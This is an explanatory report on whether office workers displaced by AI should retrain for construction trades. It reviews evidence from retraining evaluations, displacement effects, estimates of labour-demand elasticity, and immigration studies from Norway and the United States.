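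Entering a trade makes even more financial sense for a school-leaver than for the 24-year-old in the example, because a school-leaver usually has less pay to give up. If more school-leavers chose trades, AI could also displace fewer people later, because fewer would be in office jobs. But school-leavers compete with displaced workers for apprenticeships, and an employer may prefer a school-leaver, who could stay for forty years.

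### Construction jobs that use office skills

Office workers could move into construction without becoming tradespeople. Estimators work out what a job will cost, schedulers plan the order of the work, and project managers keep track of contracts, money and deadlines. In the AGC survey, 82 per cent of firms had openings for salaried staff. Of the firms looking for project managers and supervisors, 74 per cent had difficulty finding them, as did 72 per cent of those looking for estimators. A displaced insurance analyst already knows how to price a risk and read a contract, and might only need to learn how buildings are constructed.

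There aren't many of these jobs, however. BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* counts 148,000 cost estimators and 1.25 million construction managers in 2024, compared with more than 16 million people in office support. Employing 10 per cent more estimators would create fewer than 15,000 jobs.

Technicians who install and maintain data-centre equipment also combine desk work with manual work. Carrie Charles, whose staffing firm Broadstaff makes its money by finding such workers for employers, calls this "almost like a white-collar trade job" and says that specialised electricians can earn $300,000. Angelo also cites a Glassdoor estimate of $71,000 for technicians' median salary, which is a better guide to what a newcomer might eventually earn.

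AI may also threaten desk jobs in construction. When AGC asked contractors where in their firms AI would have the greatest impact, 67 per cent named estimating and bidding, 66 per cent document and contract review, 62 per cent scheduling and planning, and 49 per cent project management. A large impact needn't mean job losses, and only 8 per cent of firms expected AI and robotics to be bad for the industry. But estimators spend much of their time measuring drawings and comparing prices on a screen, and software that lets one estimator price twice as many bids could reduce the number a firm needs.

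Superintendents, who run the site day to day, are probably safer. They have to notice an unsafe scaffold, settle a dispute between two crews and decide what to do when the concrete arrives late. They are also the hardest salaried staff to find, and 75 per cent of firms looking for one reported difficulty. But few contractors would give the job to someone who had never worked on a site.

Some career changers plan to get that experience first. Quartz describes Jonathan Sterling, a 46-year-old former property executive in Florida who lost his job in 2024 and paid $2,700 for an eight-week HVAC course. He expected to start as a technician at about $25 an hour and move into management once people in the industry took him seriously. That route could suit someone with management experience and enough savings to accept low pay for a few years, but few of the clerks in the most vulnerable jobs have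 both.

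## How well has retraining worked for displaced workers?

Retraining has helped some displaced workers, but it has usually made up only part of what they lost with their jobs. Publicly funded courses in the United States have a mixed record. Programmes that train people for jobs employers are already trying to fill have done much better, though they were small and chose their participants carefully. None of the major evaluations followed office workers into the trades, so the evidence on that move is indirect.

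Most evaluations measure only whether participants earn more afterwards. Participants can gain without workers as a group benefiting, if they get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. A programme that works for a thousand people also may not work for a hundred thousand.

### Earnings after a layoff

Workers who lose a long-held job usually earn less for many years, even after they find another. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, combined the earnings histories of Pennsylvania workers with information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 per cent of their annual earnings in the long term, and their pay began to fall before they left. The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labour market and the workers' former industry.

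Losses this large make retraining more attractive. If the 42-year-old office supervisor in the earlier example lost 25 per cent of her $60,000 salary, her alternative to an electrical apprenticeship would be a $45,000 job, and she would recover the cost of training in the fifth year.

Learning a new skill may not restore all the pay a displaced worker has lost. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers lost substantial earnings even when they moved to similar firms, where their old skills should still have been useful. Some of their earlier pay must have depended on the particular job they had held, perhaps because of seniority or knowledge of how that company worked.

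Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) later confirmed in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* that the losses persist. They studied people in Washington State who lost jobs in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The workers' earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and then recovered slowly. Only 17 per cent of the loss came from leaving employers that paid all their staff unusually well.

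Unemployment benefit does little to make up this loss, since it stops when a person takes a worse-paid job. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan argued in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) that public training budgets were too small to make up much of it either.

### The randomised trial of federal training

People who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, and might have done better anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by leaving access to training to chance. The research firm Mathematica ran one for the federal government in 28 randomly chosen areas, and enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers between November 2011 and April 2013. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* compares three groups:

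- people who could use all the services of a public job centre, including funding for training
- people who could get individual help from staff but no training money from the programme for 15 months
- people who could use only the basic services open to everyone, such as job listings

Mathematica found no significant difference in earnings or employment over 30 months between people with access to training money and people with staff help alone. Those with access earned slightly less at first, while more of them were studying, and later caught up but did not earn more. On these figures, the training cost both participants and taxpayers more than it returned.

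The result is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because the two groups trained at similar rates. Half of the first group enrolled in a course, but so did 41 per cent of the second, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If training raised each trainee's pay by $5,000 a year, that nine-point gap in enrolment would make the first group's average pay only $450 higher than the second's. That is less than 3 per cent of the roughly $17,000 a year the second group earned, and a difference that small is hard to tell apart from chance.

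The courses were also short. A typical trainee started about three months after joining the study and finished five months later, so the trial provides little evidence about four-year apprenticeships. Its participants weren't much like displaced professionals either. About 77 per cent had no more than a high-school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years.

Only about 40 per cent of the people who trained for a specific occupation found work in it. Unemployment of around 8 per cent in 2012 must have made that harder, but such a low share still makes retraining a risky investment.

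Help from staff seemed to work better than training. In the survey, people who received it earned about $7,100, or 20 per cent, more over 30 months than those who received only basic services. In government employment records, which cover everyone in the trial and don't rely on memory, the gain was about $3,300, or 7 per cent, over 36 months. The smaller figure is easier to believe, because these people received on average only 27 more minutes of individual help. *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the extra tax on the higher earnings covered the cost of the service.

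### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Between 1962 and 2022, the United States had a separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs because of imports. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefit while they trained. It is the closest American precedent for a programme for workers displaced by AI, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well it worked.

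*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews the evidence, including the best-known evaluation, from 2012, which compared participants in a trade adjustment programme with similar unemployed people outside it. After four years, the participants had nearly caught up in earnings and employment, but they had not made up for the time spent training. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. However, many participants finished their courses during a deep recession, while the comparison group had looked for work before it began. Four years may also be too short for two years of training to pay off.

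In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman made a fairer comparison by studying laid-off workers whose applications for help went to stricter or more lenient government investigators. The investigators decided whether each group of workers qualified, and some approved far more applications than others. Within an industry, which investigator a group got was largely a matter of chance. The study covered about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

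To illustrate the method, suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 per cent of cases and a strict one 40 per cent, and their workers are otherwise alike. Ten years later, the lenient investigator's workers have earned an average of $15,000 more than the strict one's. Only 30 in every 100 of them were approved because their investigator was lenient, so those 30 must have gained an average of $15,000 ÷ 0.3, or $50,000, each.

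Those numbers are invented, but $50,000 is roughly what Hyman found. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained and were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from being employed more often.

The gain in annual pay was large soon after training, but it shrank and disappeared in the tenth year. Hyman suggests that the skills people learned went out of date. He found the decline only in states where training was short, which is mildly encouraging for apprenticeships, since they are long and often lead to a licence. But very few of these courses resembled an electrician's training, so this is only weak evidence about apprenticeships.

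Hyman estimates that the programme returned between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year on its costs, including the participants' lost income. His estimate applies best to borderline applications, since every investigator would approve the clearest cases. Even so, his study is better evidence than the 2012 evaluation, because it followed people for longer and relied less on finding a similar comparison group.

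The programme also offered wage insurance to workers over 50, which paid part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000. Leibenluft cites a study that compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years and were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to be in work during the first two years. The insurance brought the government more revenue than it cost. Wage insurance may be worth more than a course to a 58-year-old bookkeeper who does not want to start an apprenticeship.

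### Workers from jobs exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and two colleagues (2025) later studied people whose old jobs involved tasks that AI can do, using records from the main federal training programme between 2012 and 2023. For each of 108,215 periods of training, they paired the trainee with someone who had only received help looking for work. Both had left the same broad type of occupation, with similar exposure to AI, and had finished with the programme in the same year. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics.

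In the three quarters after training, people from the half of occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter (nearly $5,900 a year) more than the workers they were matched with. People from less exposed jobs gained more. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than exposed workers as a whole. In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute most of it to people moving into work that is less exposed to AI.

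This is the best available support for the advice to learn a trade, because it suggests that office workers gain most from leaving AI-exposed work. But caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who seem likely to succeed, which could bias the results. Hyman and colleagues argue that these decisions are partly arbitrary, and the pairs had similar earnings beforehand. Both points make serious bias less likely but don't rule it out. Three quarters is also a short follow-up, since the gains in Hyman's earlier study faded.

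The timing is a bigger problem because the largest gains came when employers were desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. Hiring had stalled by late 2026, and if AI displaced millions of people in a recession, employers could be far choosier than they were in 2022.

The trainees also had modest incomes, averaging about $40,000 a year before training. Many of those from exposed jobs had been cashiers, office clerks or customer service representatives. Karen Ni, one of the authors, warned in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against concluding that everyone should take a training course. An extra $5,900 a year is a large raise for a clerk, but a financial analyst who lost 25 per cent of a $120,000 salary would need about five times as much to make up the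 difference.

### Did retraining reduce exposure to automation?

A second study of the same federal programme, Jacobs and Canedy's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), is much less encouraging. It covers more than 23 million periods of participation, most of which involved only advice or help finding a job. Just 4.5 per cent included formal training. Where the records showed people's jobs before and after, 27 per cent had returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

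Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1. Half of the score measures the change in pay, and the other half measures whether the new job involves less of the routine mental and manual work that earlier computers and machines took over. They counted any score above zero as a success. 61 per cent of trainees succeeded, compared with 58 per cent of people who had no training.

Registered apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer did better, each with a success rate of 71 per cent. Short job-readiness courses had a slightly higher success rate, at 73 per cent, but Jacobs and Canedy think these mostly moved people quickly into routine jobs.

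Apprentices were more likely to see some improvement, but their average pay gain was about the same as that of people with no training, and their new jobs were no less routine than their old ones. They were also younger than other participants and more likely to have a job already. When Jacobs and Canedy compared apprentices with similar people, apprenticeship still raised the score, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.038, while training in general lowered it by 0.009. Both effects are small. The apprenticeship estimate rests on only 1,483 pairs that were still not closely alike, and Jacobs and Canedy call such estimates suggestive.

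The records contain only 12,893 periods of apprenticeship, about one in every 1,800, and just 15 per cent of those had enough information for a score. People who left the programme without finding work have no score, which probably makes every type of training look better than it was.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether training works, partly because they measure different things. A cashier who becomes a truck driver may earn more but still do routine work. Much of the improvement in pay could also have happened without training, since people often enrol just after their earnings have dipped. Both studies try to correct for this by matching, but the correction may not have fully succeeded. Jacobs and Canedy also acknowledge that the scoring is limited because jobs with less routine work, including many professional jobs, can be more exposed to AI.

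Few of the trainees seem to have become tradespeople. The most common job after training was truck driver, at 16 per cent, followed by registered nurse and practical nurse. Public programmes mostly move cashiers and call-centre workers into jobs that need a few weeks of training or that hospitals are always trying to fill. They have little experience of helping office workers become electricians.

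### Why sector-based programmes did better

Employers help design sector-based training for specific jobs they are currently filling. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* reports that evaluations of programmes such as WorkAdvance and Project QUEST found earnings gains of 11 to 40 per cent that lasted well beyond the course. Project QUEST, which trains people in San Antonio, Texas, for health-care jobs, was still raising participants' earnings by more than $5,000 a year nine years after they enrolled. The gains Hyman found from Trade Adjustment Assistance were much less durable.

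Quartz attributes the difference to training people for jobs that already existed. A hospital that needs nurses can tell a college what to teach and hire the graduates, so fewer end up like the trainees in Mathematica's trial, most of whom never worked in the field they studied. These programmes also gave people more support than a training voucher does, including advice, help with practical problems and introductions to employers.

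Both programmes also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation before admitting them. The evaluators randomly divided people who had already passed the screening, so it doesn't invalidate the measured gains. But the results apply only to people who could pass, and a broader group of applicants might gain less.

Most participants had low incomes, which makes a given gain larger as a percentage. A $6,000 raise is a 40 per cent gain for someone earning $15,000, but it would replace less than half of what the office supervisor would lose if her pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000. Many displaced professionals already have the study habits and references that these programmes help people acquire, so they may benefit less from that support.

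Choosing the right sector has become harder. One of the most successful parts of WorkAdvance trained people in New York for entry-level computer support, which was sensible in 2011 but would be doubtful now. Designing a course around current vacancies also works best when the course is short, and training an electrician takes a long time.

Apprenticeships resemble these programmes because they come with a job and often select their applicants. The evidence from WorkAdvance and Project QUEST is therefore a good reason for a displaced worker to accept an apprenticeship if one is available, but a much weaker reason to pay for a trade-school course in the hope that a contractor will be hiring afterwards.

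### Do participants take jobs from other people?

A normal trial compares people who receive help with people who don't. If the first group gets jobs that the second would otherwise have had, the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the second group does worse than it would have without the programme. The programme then looks successful even though no more people are in work.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment in France to detect this, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* They studied young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each market would be offered help finding a job (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose which people would get the offer. This let them compare people without help in markets where many others had it with people in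 markets where nobody did.

The numbers below are invented to show why that second comparison matters. Each town has 100 jobseekers.

| | Town A: nobody gets help | Town B: half get help |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers with help who find work | – | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Jobseekers without help who find work | 20 of 100 (20%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Total who find work | 20 | 20 |

Comparing Town B with Town A shows that the help only changed who got the jobs. An evaluator who looked only at Town B would wrongly conclude that help raises the chance of finding work by four percentage points.

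In an experiment by Crépon and colleagues, people who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months. The researchers found that these gains soon faded and had come partly at the expense of other jobseekers, particularly in weak labour markets and where people competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme brought very little net benefit.

The French result casts doubt on the most positive finding from Mathematica's trial. The staff help that raised earnings in the trial was similar to the service studied in France, and the trial took place when unemployment was high. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other jobseekers, in which case the net increase in tax revenue was also smaller than it appeared.

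Unlike help with job hunting, training can give people new skills. If a contractor can't find a qualified electrician, a newly qualified one fills a job that would have stayed empty, so no other worker loses out. Hyman offers some evidence that retraining did more than help some job seekers get ahead of others. In areas with high unemployment, it made displaced workers 28 percentage points more likely to switch industry and 20 points more likely to move to a different local labour market. Moving reduces competition for jobs in the places they left, though they may compete with people where they arrive.

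In the trades, retrained workers are more likely to crowd out other people when they enter training than when they finish it. Where apprenticeships are scarce, a former accountant who gets one has probably taken it from a school-leaver. The accountant gains, so this would count as a success in an evaluation, but four years later the country has no more electricians than if the school-leaver had been trained instead.

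### Would the results hold at a hundred times the scale?

The WorkAdvance trial involved about 2,500 people, but half were in a comparison group, so the programme itself served about 1,250. A programme a hundred times as large would take about 125,000 people, a quarter of those who lose their jobs each year in the middle scenario. That is also well above the 72,700 openings a year that the government projects for electricians, and other entrants would fill most of those openings anyway.

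A larger programme would have to accept people a smaller one turns away. Suppose a programme admits the most suitable 20 of every 100 applicants and raises their earnings by $5,000 a year. If it then admits everyone, and the other 80 gain only $1,000 each, the average gain falls to $1,800. The cost per person stays the same or rises, since the best instructors and the most willing employers are probably already involved. More graduates would also compete with one another, which could lower their pay.

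Past programmes were far smaller than widespread displacement would require. Leibenluft compares Trade Adjustment Assistance with the roughly 2 million American jobs lost to Chinese competition. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. According to Jacobs and Canedy, the current federal programme spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for around 200,000 people, or roughly $2,500 each. Many of the areas in Mathematica's trial ran out of training money.

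Longer training with income support costs far more. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, according to Hyman, training costs an average of $10,000 a year and extended unemployment benefits average $15,000, so two years cost $50,000 per person. Offering that to everyone in the middle scenario would cost $25 billion a year, fifty times current spending on vouchers. In the high scenario it would cost $100 billion. Apprenticeships would be cheaper for the government because employers pay the wages, but employers can only offer them if they have enough work.

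Deciding who qualifies would also be difficult. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped only people who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and officials approved no applications in its first six years. Proving that AI was responsible would be even harder because employers' stated reasons for layoffs are so unreliable. Leibenluft argues that most help should go to displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, which would avoid the delay of proving the cause but cost more.

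Support would also have to last as long as the training. Officials approved 81 per cent of applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1980, but fewer than 15 per cent in each of the next two years, after a new administration took a stricter approach. Such a change might not affect a worker on a six-month course, but an apprentice who relied on the money to pay a mortgage could lose it with three years of training left.

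## What happens to pay and jobs if many people retrain at once?

Adding a million workers to American construction would probably lower pay there by 5 to 15 per cent, unless demand for building also grew. Demand could grow because the country needs more homes and power lines, but people who have lost well-paid jobs buy fewer houses and new kitchens. Pay would fall most in work that anyone can enter, such as painting and labouring, and least in trades that require a licence.

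### The objection

Critics of the advice to learn a trade can accept that electricians are scarce today. Their objection runs like this:

1. The advice treats demand for tradespeople as unlimited: however many people train, each will find work at about today's pay.
2. Demand actually depends on the price of building work, customers' incomes and the number of projects ready to start.
3. If none of those changes, employers will take on many more tradespeople only at lower pay.
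4. AI would reduce many customers' incomes in the same years as it sent people into the trades.
5. So a move that pays off for one worker can fail for a million who make it together.

*“Learn to code” they said*, from the newsletter collapse2050, cites programming as a precedent. Many people followed the advice to learn programming, and basic coding became overcrowded. The comparison is loose, since AI has also taken over some of the coding, but long training makes the same mistake easy in the trades because people choose careers based on current pay. If electricians' pay is high in 2027, many people may start training at once, qualify in 2031 and find that pay has dropped, after which too few will start. Economists call this cycle a cobweb.

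### How far pay could fall

The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employment changes when pay changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity is negative because employers hire more people when pay falls. At an elasticity of −1, a 1 per cent pay cut raises employment by 1 per cent.

Call the increase in the number of workers S per cent, and the increase in demand at unchanged pay D per cent. If everyone is to find work, employment has to grow by S, partly through D and partly through a change in pay:

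S = D + e × change in pay

Rearranged, with e as the elasticity:

change in pay = (S − D) ÷ e

Construction employs about 8 million people. A million more, after subtracting everyone who retires or leaves, would make S 12.5 per cent.

| Elasticity | Demand falls 5% | Demand unchanged | Demand rises 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −35% | −25% | −15% |
| −1 | −17.5% | −12.5% | −7.5% |
| −2 | −8.75% | −6.25% | −3.75% |

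The right-hand column is close to the official forecast, in which construction employment grows by 5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. In that case, about 400,000 of the million would find work at today's pay, and employers would hire the other 600,000 only if pay fell.

A drop of 12.5 per cent would cut an electrician's median pay from $63,190 to about $55,300. For the 42-year-old office supervisor whose alternative was a $48,000 office job, the apprenticeship would pay off at age 52 instead of 47. A drop of 25 per cent would cut the median to about $47,400, and the supervisor would never recover the cost of training.

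The formula is accurate only for small changes, and these changes are large. If the elasticity stays at −0.5, an exact calculation gives a 21 per cent fall in pay instead of 25, and 29 per cent instead of 35 when demand also drops. Nobody knows whether the elasticity would stay constant, because researchers have mostly studied much smaller changes.

The table also assumes that existing workers stay however far their pay falls. If 0.5 per cent of them left for every 1 per cent fall in pay, then at an elasticity of −1 pay would fall by 8.3 per cent instead of 12.5, but about 330,000 people would have left, one for every three who arrived. Where union agreements or minimum rates stop pay from falling, the extra workers would raise unemployment instead.

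### Which elasticity is realistic

The three elasticities have very different origins. The −2 is based on measurements in *Immigration and Wages* (Bratsberg and Raaum, 2012), which estimated how much immigration lowered pay in Norwegian building trades. The results imply an elasticity between about −1.5 and −2.3.

The −1 is an assumption economists often make for convenience. *Opening the Floodgates* (Ulltveit-Moe, Moxnes and colleagues, 2019), for example, assumes that the total spent on each occupation is a fixed share of national income, so if pay falls by 1 per cent, the same money employs about 1 per cent more people.

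The −0.5 is only illustrative, but a textbook formula shows how it could arise:

elasticity = −(labour's share of costs × customers' response to price + other inputs' share × ease of substitution)

If wages are a third of building costs, customers buy 1 per cent more building for each 1 per cent fall in price, and builders have little scope to use labour in place of machines and factory-made parts (0.25 on this scale), the result is −(⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.25), or −0.5. For the result to be −2 with the same cost share and scope for substitution, customers would have to buy 5.5 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price, which is hard to believe of a whole industry.

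The Norwegian estimate can be so much larger because it compares trades with each other. When painting becomes cheaper relative to plumbing, customers can have more painting done and put off the new bathroom. They can't switch like this if pay falls in every trade at once. So for a million people spread across construction, −1 is probably a better guide than −2, and the effect could be weaker still.

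### When customers lose their jobs

The calculations so far assume that demand for tradespeople is independent of the number of newcomers, but AI would affect both. For example, a manager who is laid off and starts an apprenticeship might also cancel a planned loft conversion. Firms with fewer staff need less office space, and collapse2050 adds that lower income-tax receipts could lead governments to cut public works.

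Displaced workers who earn less would spend less on construction, and a rough calculation shows how much work builders might lose. Suppose AI displaces 15 million people over a decade, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, from jobs paying $60,000, and that each ends up earning 25 per cent less, the long-term loss that Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. Together they would lose $225 billion a year. If they would have spent a tenth of that on homes and renovations, builders would lose $22.5 billion of work, or about 78,000 jobs at ABC's ratio of jobs to spending, which is 1 per cent of the construction workforce. If the displaced workers lost 70 per cent of their pay, the figure would be nearly 3 per cent. Halving the construction of ordinary offices would eliminate another 1 per cent of construction jobs.

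Lost income and empty offices alone would cut demand by about 5 per cent at worst. Demand could fall further if people fear for their jobs, because those who expect to lose them don't take out mortgages. Construction lost nearly three in ten of its jobs in the housing slump after 2006.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model to explain why companies might automate so much that they damage their own sales. In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are workers. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker recovers part of the lost income from a new job or from benefits, and cuts spending on the firms' products because of the rest:

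spending lost = share of income spent on these firms' products × (1 − share of lost income recovered) × wage

In their illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages. For every $100 of wages a firm automates away, it saves $70, and the displaced workers spend $35 less on the firms' products. But with ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 in sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

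Each further job is harder to automate than the last, so a firm stops when the cost of fitting AI into the work reaches $66.50, which is what it saves by automating the job minus the sales it loses from its own layoff. The ten firms would stop at $35 if they decided together, so by acting separately they automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. No firm can gain by holding back alone, because the others' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

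The amount of damage depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover.

| Share of lost income recovered | Spending lost per $100 of wages automated |
|---|---|
| 30% | $35 |
| 75% | $12.50 |
| 100% | $0 |
| 120% | $10 gained |

Retraining matters in this model because it raises that share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that skilled jobs in data centres and energy could even push it above 100 per cent, in which case layoffs would increase total spending. A customer service representative on $43,000 who becomes an electrician on the median wage earns 147 per cent of their old pay, while an accountant on $82,000 who does the same earns 77 per cent. In the first year of an apprenticeship, the customer service representative earns only 73 per cent. If a million newcomers pushed pay down, all these percentages would fall.

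They think a share above 100 per cent is unlikely, since displaced workers have consistently ended up with less than they lost. But their illustrative 30 per cent looks too pessimistic, because the Pennsylvania study they cite implies about 75 per cent.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products. With the illustrative numbers, the incentive to automate too much would disappear if owners spent half of that profit on them. For construction, the assumption is plainly wrong at the moment, because technology companies are spending more than $100 billion a year on data centres. While that spending lasts, actual and expected AI profits are paying for electricians' work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their finding as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

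### Why the amount of work is not fixed

*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that pessimists about AI commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is only so much work to go round. The firm invests in AI companies. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 per cent by 2017. Farm output nearly tripled, and the workers went into factories, shops, hospitals and offices. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but the pay of those who remain has risen from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average.

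The history is accurate, and it refutes the claim that AI must leave millions permanently without work. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about the trades. If the amount of work were truly fixed, the elasticity would be zero, and no pay cut would create any jobs. At an elasticity of −1, a million newcomers all find work, but pay still falls by an eighth.

The better reply is that demand will grow. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that automation could cause this, because when machines make some things cheaply, people spend the money they save on other things. He cites research that attributes more than 75 per cent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

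This reply is strong if AI raises output per worker by 15 per cent, as Goldman assumes. If displaced workers also found new jobs, national income would rise by about as much. If people kept spending the same share of it on building, demand for construction would also grow by about 15 per cent, more than the 12.5 per cent increase in workers. At an elasticity of −1, pay would then rise by about 2.5 per cent despite a million newcomers.

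Each of those conditions could fail. The gains might go mostly to shareholders who already own large houses, or people might spend them on something else. Imas himself expects the money to go towards work that customers value partly because a person does it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Few people value wiring for that reason. His argument gives displaced workers some hope of finding a job, but little reason to expect that job to be in the trades.

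Growth may also come too late for an electrician who qualifies in 2031 and needs customers that year. A reader commenting on a16z's essay pointed out that its historical examples took 20 to 50 years.

### How much work is waiting

There is enough unmet need for housing to keep builders busy. The Planning Report (2025) puts the American housing shortage at 3.7 million homes. Howard, Wang and Zhang (2024) report in *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* that the country has added an average of 1.1 million homes a year since 2011, about a third fewer than it needed. Other countries have similar gaps. Germany's incoming government set a target in 2021 of 400,000 new homes a year, but builders completed about 250,000 in 2024.

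Ending America's housing shortage over ten years would take 370,000 extra homes a year. At $300,000 a home, that would support about 380,000 jobs, nearly 5 per cent of the construction workforce. Upgrading the power grid might add another 2 per cent, if half of the $1 trillion that JPMorgan thinks the grid needs by 2035 goes to building work rather than equipment. Together, these jobs would offset more than half of the increase in workers from a million newcomers. At an elasticity of −1, pay would still fall by about 5 or 6 per cent. Once the housing shortage ended, the extra home builders would need other work.

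But the need for more homes creates work only if somebody can pay for them. Despite the shortage, American permits for new homes were down 7.4 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cheaper labour would help buyers a little. If wages are a third of the cost of a $300,000 house, a 12.5 per cent pay cut lowers the price by $12,500 and saves the buyer about $80 a month on a 30-year mortgage at 6.5 per cent. The same cut costs an electrician about $660 a month. By contrast, lower interest rates or looser land-use rules would increase house building and raise tradespeople's pay.

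### What immigration did to builders' pay in Norway

The best evidence on a sudden increase in builders comes from immigration, because no country has moved a million office workers into the trades. Bratsberg and Raaum studied Norway from 1998 to 2005, when many of the newcomers came from Sweden, Poland and the Baltic states. Electricians there need a government certificate, and most foreigners had to pass tests to get one. Carpenters and painters faced no such barrier. The immigrant share of workers doubled in carpentry firms and rose by half in painting firms, but it barely changed in electrical and plumbing firms. All four trades went through the same building boom, so electricians' and plumbers' pay shows roughly what carpenters and painters would have earned without the newcomers.

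Using the pay records of about 217,000 Norwegian-born workers, Bratsberg and Raaum found that a 10 per cent increase in the number of immigrants in a trade lowered pay by about 0.6 per cent. Immigrants were only 8.5 per cent of the workforce, so the increase added less than 1 per cent to the number of workers. Newcomers equal to 1 per cent of the native workforce therefore lowered native workers' pay by about 0.66 per cent, or by 0.44 per cent if the records missed a third of the immigrants. On the same basis, a million newcomers to American construction would lower pay by 5.5 to 8 per cent.

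Carpenters and electricians employed outside construction showed no comparable gap in pay growth, so it is unlikely that something else was holding carpenters back. Pay in the exposed trades still rose, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

The effect did not show up at all in average pay, because the lowest-paid Norwegians tended to leave the industry as immigrants arrived, which raised the average for those who remained. Painters' average pay grew by 3.7 per cent a year, but by only 2.7 per cent once Bratsberg and Raaum excluded people who had left the industry. An official who judged a mass retraining campaign by average pay in the trades could miss a similar effect.

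Of the Norwegians who had worked in construction before 2001, 27 per cent had left the industry by 2005. Half of those who left had jobs elsewhere, while 36 per cent were receiving benefits. Workers were more likely to move onto benefits in trades with a higher immigrant share, although Bratsberg and Raaum can't show that immigration was the cause.

Customers gained, because prices rose more slowly in the trades that took in newcomers. Ulltveit-Moe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger wave of immigration that followed the European Union's expansion in 2004, when the immigrant share of Norwegian employment rose from 7 to 17 per cent. They compared occupations that need little Norwegian, such as carpentry, with those that need a lot, such as childcare. Over ten years, pay grew by 18 per cent less in occupations with large inflows than in those with small ones. Industries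 that relied on the cheaper labour also expanded faster, which is consistent with the view that the amount of work is not fixed.

In the model, native workers as a whole neither gained nor lost much, because some moved into better-paid occupations. American builders might find such a move harder, because the occupations that immigrants entered least depended on language, and AI is now most capable in many of those jobs.

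Retraining differs from immigration in other ways too. Immigrants usually arrive able to work, whereas retrained office workers would enter gradually, which gives demand more time to grow. But most immigrants also add to demand by renting homes and buying food, while displaced office workers were already customers and would have less to spend than before. The Norwegian case is closer to retraining in this respect than most, since about half of the immigrant builders were not registered residents and typically kept their main home abroad.

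### What happened when American builders lost workers

American deportations provide a test of the opposite case, a loss of workers. Under the Secure Communities programme, which began in 2008, the federal government checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. It had removed more than 300,000 people by 2013. Counties joined in different years, so Howard and colleagues could compare those that had joined with those still waiting.

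US-born workers did not replace all the workers who left, although they would have if the number of construction jobs were fixed. In less skilled jobs, such as labouring, roofing and carpentry, they filled only 21 to 63 per cent of the jobs lost. In more skilled occupations, such as electricians and plumbers, US-born workers lost jobs as well. By the third year, an average county of about half a million people had just over 1,300 fewer skilled construction workers, and US-born workers made up nearly three-quarters of that drop. For US-born construction workers of all skill levels combined, the loss is statistically significant only in the first year.

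Home building slowed sharply. Over four years, such a county gained nearly 2,000 fewer new homes, about as many as it builds in a normal year. Builders did not pay much more to replace the missing workers. Construction pay rose by 4.6 per cent relative to other pay, mostly because other pay fell.

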